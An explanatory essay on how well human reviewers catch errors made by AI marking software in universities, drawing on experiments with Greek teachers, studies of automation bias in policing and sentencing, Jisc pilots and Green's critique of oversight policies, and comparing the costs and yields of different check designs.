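To find out what oversight adds, researchers could give four groups of students the same failing mark on an essay. They would tell the first group that a lecturer marked it and the second that software did. They would tell the third that a lecturer read the essay and could change the software's mark, and the fourth that a lecturer approved 120 of the software's marks in an hour. If the third and fourth groups were equally satisfied, a university could gain students' acceptance with a token review. Whether reviewers catch mistakes is a separate question, but if students can't tell the two kinds of review apart, their satisfaction gives the university no reason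 to pay for the careful one.

### What the ratings measure

Researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Gsenger and Strle (2021), in *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, found that others had defined it as an attitude, a behaviour, a relationship and a pattern of brain activity. Biały and colleagues add that authors often use trust, acceptance and attitude interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared an average of more than 100 times in each publication they reviewed, but only about a tenth of the publications dealt specifically with trust.

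Lee asked people how much they trusted the manager or the algorithm to make good-quality decisions. Expecting good decisions is only part of being willing to accept them. A student can believe that software marks as well as her lecturer and still refuse to let it decide whether she graduates. Researchers who measured only expected quality would count her as trusting the software.

Nearly 60 per cent of the publications in the review by Biały and colleagues relied on surveys, and only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. Invented stories let researchers study reactions to decisions they couldn't impose on people, such as failing students at random. Lee wrote her stories about other people because participants are then less inclined to give the answer they think they should. But participants who rate the café worker's treatment don't face its consequences themselves, such as having to find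 a babysitter that afternoon.

People can accept a machine's decision even when they shouldn't. Gsenger and Strle describe an experiment in which people could earn five dollars for each maze they solved and pay two dollars for an algorithm's help. Some learned that the algorithm was right 75 per cent of the time, while others learned what share of people had used it. The information about other users persuaded people most. Gsenger and Strle report that those who took the algorithm's help performed worst.

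If a university told students that most of its competitors use its marking program, more of them might accept their marks, even though the marks would be the same. Researchers could test how much acceptance depends on quality by varying the program's faults as well as its label. They could tell one group that the program marks second-language writers as accurately as everyone else, and another that it takes five marks off second-language writers' essays. If the second group was nearly as willing to accept the marks, the university would have no reason to treat acceptance as evidence that its program was fair.

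## Experiments on whether a human check corrects the machine

Students can be satisfied with a review that misses every mistake, so a university whose lecturers check marks given by software also has to find out how often they correct a wrong one. In an experiment with Greek teachers, participants removed only about half of an obvious error that hurt a student, and rather less when they believed an AI had made it.

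### One exercise with a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece for *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student's exercise from her own field, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that she could change. In one version, four answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random which teachers to tell that the 5 came from a colleague and which to tell that it came from an AI grader.

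The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the harsh 5 in place had an error of 3 points, and one who raised it to 8 had none. The last column gives the effect of the AI label after statistical adjustment, with the range of uncertainty in brackets.

| | Average error: colleague's mark | Average error: AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
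| Harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

If every teacher had either fully corrected the harsh mark or left it unchanged, these averages would mean that 46 in 100 kept the colleague's mark and 53 in 100 kept the AI's.

The paper reports that the error in harsh marks was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, about 14 per cent of the 1.39 average for colleagues' marks. The larger figure comes from adjusting for differences between teachers. Even with random assignment, one group may by chance contain more teachers who mark accurately whatever the label. Goulas and his colleagues therefore allowed for each teacher's subject and county, which raised the estimated difference to 0.26. Also allowing for characteristics such as age, education and how generously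 the teacher had marked an earlier exercise raised it to 0.302, which is 22 per cent of the unrounded average of 1.386.

The calculation is legitimate, but its range of uncertainty runs from about 7 to 36 per cent, so the 14 per cent from the raw averages also fits the data. Either figure amounts to two or three marks out of 100, enough to turn a 40 into a 38.

The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks, but the range is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The two separate estimates therefore can't establish that the label mattered more for harsh marks, but a direct test found that it did. Under either label, teachers left nearly two of the three undeserved points in place, and a student who gets those points has no reason to complain.

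### Less trust and more reliance

After marking the work, the teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and how well they could follow the reasoning. They rated the AI less favourably than the colleague in both versions. When the marks were lenient, the gap was around 2 points on most of these qualities, on a scale from −5 to +5. The teachers averaged about −1 when asked whether they would be willing to let AI grade at all. The headline of Monash University's press release on the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, misstates the result.

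These teachers trusted the AI less, yet relied on it more when its mark was harsh. A university can't conclude that its lecturers will check marking software carefully just because they say in a survey that they are sceptical of it.

It is unclear why this happened. The researchers suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, and attribute 73 per cent of the effect to its perceived ability and 47 per cent to its perceived responsibility. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so they must overlap. The paper also contradicts itself. It reports that teachers thought the human grader more able in both versions, but its explanation for the harsh version depends on teachers thinking the AI more able. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the AI to suit the mark they had just left in place. The researchers call this part of their evidence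 suggestive.

The press release also claims that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper instead shows that the gap between the two labels was large in these groups, which could also happen if they corrected colleagues' marks unusually well and handled the AI's marks no worse than anyone else. The differences between groups are also uncertain, as the paper acknowledges.

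### What the exercise leaves out

The task was easier than real marking because teachers could find the fair mark by counting the right answers. That makes the remaining errors more worrying, since an essay has no right answers to count. But no real student received the mark, and half the teachers who finished the survey did so in about seven minutes. Teachers might check more carefully when they know the pupil, though a lecturer with a large pile of essays to mark overnight might check less carefully.

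Every teacher saw a proposed mark of 5, so no group marked the same work unaided. Some teachers may give 7 for four right answers out of five whatever mark is proposed, and the experiment can't separate that habit from the effect of the proposed 5. The results still held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

The researchers also chose the mark themselves and only labelled it as the AI's. It was wrong by three points out of ten, which is a large error and easy to see. Real marking software makes subtler mistakes, such as marking a brilliant essay down to 66, and a lecturer who sees that mark while reading the essay may judge it merely good.

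### Officials who accept too much or override too much

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a lecturer approves the software's mark of 38 for a plainly good essay. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a lecturer never opens an essay that the software didn't flag. The Greek experiment tested only errors of commission.

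People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with a sample of the public. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Although the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, they were apparently no more willing than the public to take good advice.

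Both the wrong marks a reviewer misses and the correct marks she changes matter to a marking department. Suppose software marks 1,000 short answers and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these but also spoils 45 of the 900 correct marks (5 per cent), so 105 are now wrong. If the university counts only her corrections, it will wrongly conclude that her review improved the marking.

Public officials have trusted algorithms both too much and too little. Green reports that police officers in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently detained defendants whom algorithms had recommended releasing before trial.

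People seem to follow advice more readily when it fits their existing opinion or prejudice, a habit called selective adherence. *'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may well reject a foolish recommendation, but they may equally reject a sound one that contradicts a prejudice, so a fair system would do little to correct an unfair officer. Similarly, a lecturer might accept an automated mark of 38 for a student she expects little from and question the same mark for a student she admires.

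Such a pattern is hard to see in any single case. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges who saw the same risk score used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together. A university could ask lecturers for a one-line reason for every mark, including those they leave unchanged, and compare the changes across groups of students.

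Explanations from the software do not reliably help people catch its mistakes. Lumbroso summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. People became better at telling good answers from bad when the explanation gave them something to check, such as a source. A comment that an essay "lacks critical depth" therefore only makes the mark of 38 seem more authoritative, whereas a lecturer can look up the date if the comment says that the third paragraph misdates a treaty.

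### The cost of a real check

British colleges and universities have met the same problem in daily work. Jisc, an education technology body, ran the pilots at 38 institutions. According to its report *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), lecturers who saw an AI evaluation that looked complete risked being influenced by it, and they could end up only glancing at the essay and the feedback before clicking "next".

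Jisc attributes this to the institutions' reason for using AI, not to laziness. They wanted to reduce workload, so their staff had to be able to rely on it to some extent. If a lecturer puts great effort into reviewing both the essay and the feedback, Jisc asks, "what is the purpose of using AI at all?" Williamson describes the same difficulty for exam boards, where human review can easily cancel the efficiency that made AI attractive.

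Software that drafts comments can still save a careful lecturer some time, but any larger saving requires spending less time reading. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, gives up part of the claim that AI saves time. He suggests that it may instead let academics give richer and faster feedback for the same effort. That would benefit students, but it may disappoint a finance director who bought the software to cut marking hours.

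Jisc found an approach it calls dual marking successful. The lecturer reads the essay and makes notes before she sees the AI's feedback. She then criticises the AI's draft and gives it her notes for a second version. Making notes first should help, though notes such as "clear structure, weak evidence" could fit a mark of either 38 or 48. Writing down a mark as well would protect her judgement better.

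Graide, one of the tools in the pilots, suggests comments that the lecturer has previously made on similar work instead of using a language model. She checks that they reflect her earlier judgements. This makes the suggestions easier to verify, but if she has always been too hard on unconventional essays, the tool will offer her the same harsh comments again, and they will look right to her.

Jisc drew these findings from community sessions, feedback forms and conversations with participants. Nobody planted wrong marks to test whether staff would notice them, so the pilots show where staff felt the difficulty but not how many errors they missed. FE News reports that participants also found the least risk in formative assessment, which students do for feedback and where a wrong mark does them little harm.

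### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches to oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the software, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All three approaches depend on people being able to supervise an algorithm, and he argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't. Even training and explicit instructions to verify the output don't eliminate automation bias, so the AI Act's requirement to help supervisors remain aware of it may achieve little.

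He thinks the task of checking an algorithm is part of the problem. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which can be harder than making a prediction.

Green's second argument is that these policies do harm. Because a person appears to be in charge, the public and politicians accept systems they would otherwise reject, and the agency can blame that person when something goes wrong. His example is the Detroit police, who arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they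 chose the system.

He finds a similar evasion in the *Loomis* case. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But there is no reason to use a score unless it may sometimes change a sentence, and the court needed to decide whether this one was good enough to do that. Reminding judges that they have discretion didn't settle the question.

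A university could do the same. Once it has promised that a lecturer checks every mark, it is under less pressure to repair a program that marks down second-language writers. When a student finds the error, the university can blame the lecturer for missing it, even though it gave her thirty seconds per essay.

However, the claim that people can't supervise algorithms is too strong. The Greek teachers removed roughly half of the harsh error, so students were better off with their check than without it. Green himself mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses a predictive model to help decide which families to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that when the model's scores were wrong, the agency's staff overrode many of them. The same paper cites research on three conditions that a university can influence. Time pressure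 and complex tasks increased excessive reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it.

Slosser, Aasa and Olsen agree in *Trustworthy AI* that putting a person into the process guarantees nothing, but they propose redesigning the check. They would give part of an authority's cases to both a caseworker and an algorithm. Each would draft a decision in the same format, and an official who didn't know which draft was which would choose the better one. In marking, this would remove the effect of the AI label and show the university, case by case, how the software compared with its staff. They haven't reported a trial, and their method suits decisions with standard forms better than long essays. It also costs more than ordinary human work, since two people deal with each case.

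Green's second argument still holds despite these replies, because it applies even when reviewers do their job well. A reviewer who catches every individual mistake may still make a system that nobody should use seem legitimate. Inspectors at the Dutch student finance agency, for example, couldn't have corrected a discriminatory selection of whom to visit by conducting the visits carefully. Under Green's proposal, before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the task and that experiments support the proposed human check, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

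He doesn't want a person in every decision, either. He would leave a decision mainly to the software if it needs little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. The deduction for a late essay is one such decision. He would not use an untrustworthy algorithm at all for decisions that need a lot of discretion.

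The demand for evidence seems reasonable, and a university could meet it fairly cheaply. Before buying marking software, it could give its own lecturers a set of marks that includes deliberate errors, then count how many correct marks they make wrong as well as how many errors they fix. Requiring public approval for every marking tool would be excessive, but a vote by an academic board that includes students might serve the same purpose.

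### What each kind of check catches

This example compares the main designs. Software has marked 1,000 essays, and 60 of its marks are seriously wrong, 30 too low and 30 too high. Marking an essay takes a lecturer 20 minutes. The example assumes, generously, that she finds every serious error if she marks without seeing the software's mark. If she reads the whole essay with that mark in view, she finds half of the serious errors, roughly in line with the Greek result. If she approves marks at one a minute, she finds a tenth.

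| Check | Lecturers' hours | Errors corrected | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off at one essay a minute | 17 | 6 | Nearly everyone with a wrong mark |
| Full review with the software's mark in view | 333 | 30 | Students whose wrong mark looks plausible |
| Parallel marking, with a third look at 150 disagreements | 383 | 60 | In practice, students whom lecturer and software misjudge alike |
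| Blind marking of a random tenth | 33 | 6 | Students outside the sample |
| Review on appeal, if 50 students appeal, 15 of them with marks that are too low | 17 | 15 | Students who don't appeal |

Full review with the mark in view is a poor choice, since parallel marking takes only 50 hours more and corrects twice as many errors. Both take at least as long as marking the essays without software, so a university that needs to save time will be tempted to use the quicker checks, which do quite different things.

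Sign-off and sampling each correct six marks, but only sampling lets the university estimate how many errors remain. Six errors in a sample of 100 essays suggest that between about 2 and 13 per cent of all the marks are seriously wrong, and the university can then stop using the program or have people re-mark the rest. A random sample is still a weak test for bias. If second-language writers wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays, the sample would contain only about ten of theirs, so the university should deliberately include more.

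It could also choose essays by their risk of error. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's mark when it gives full credit and having people concentrate on partly correct or ambiguous answers. This protects students well, because an answer with full marks can't have been marked too low. But undeserved full marks go uncorrected, and the approach saves little checking with essays, because they hardly ever get 100.

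The obvious essays to check are those with marks near a boundary. OpRaise found that the software performed worst on these and on the work of the strongest and weakest students. A university could have staff mark in parallel every essay that the software puts within five marks of the pass mark. Marking 150 such essays would take 50 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. This check would catch an essay wrongly failed with a 38. It would miss an outstanding essay given 66, because a 66 does not look suspicious, so the university would still need the random sample.

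Review on appeal corrects more errors per hour than any other check in the table, because students look for the errors themselves. Green objects that such a review helps people only after the harm has happened. Review on appeal also corrects none of the 30 marks that are too high.

In the Greek experiment, teachers deferred more to the AI on harsh marks. This is another weakness in appeals, because students appeal almost only against marks that seem too harsh. A reviewer who sees "38, automated marking" may be less willing to change the mark than if a colleague had given it. The university can avoid this at no cost by sending the reviewer the essay without the mark.
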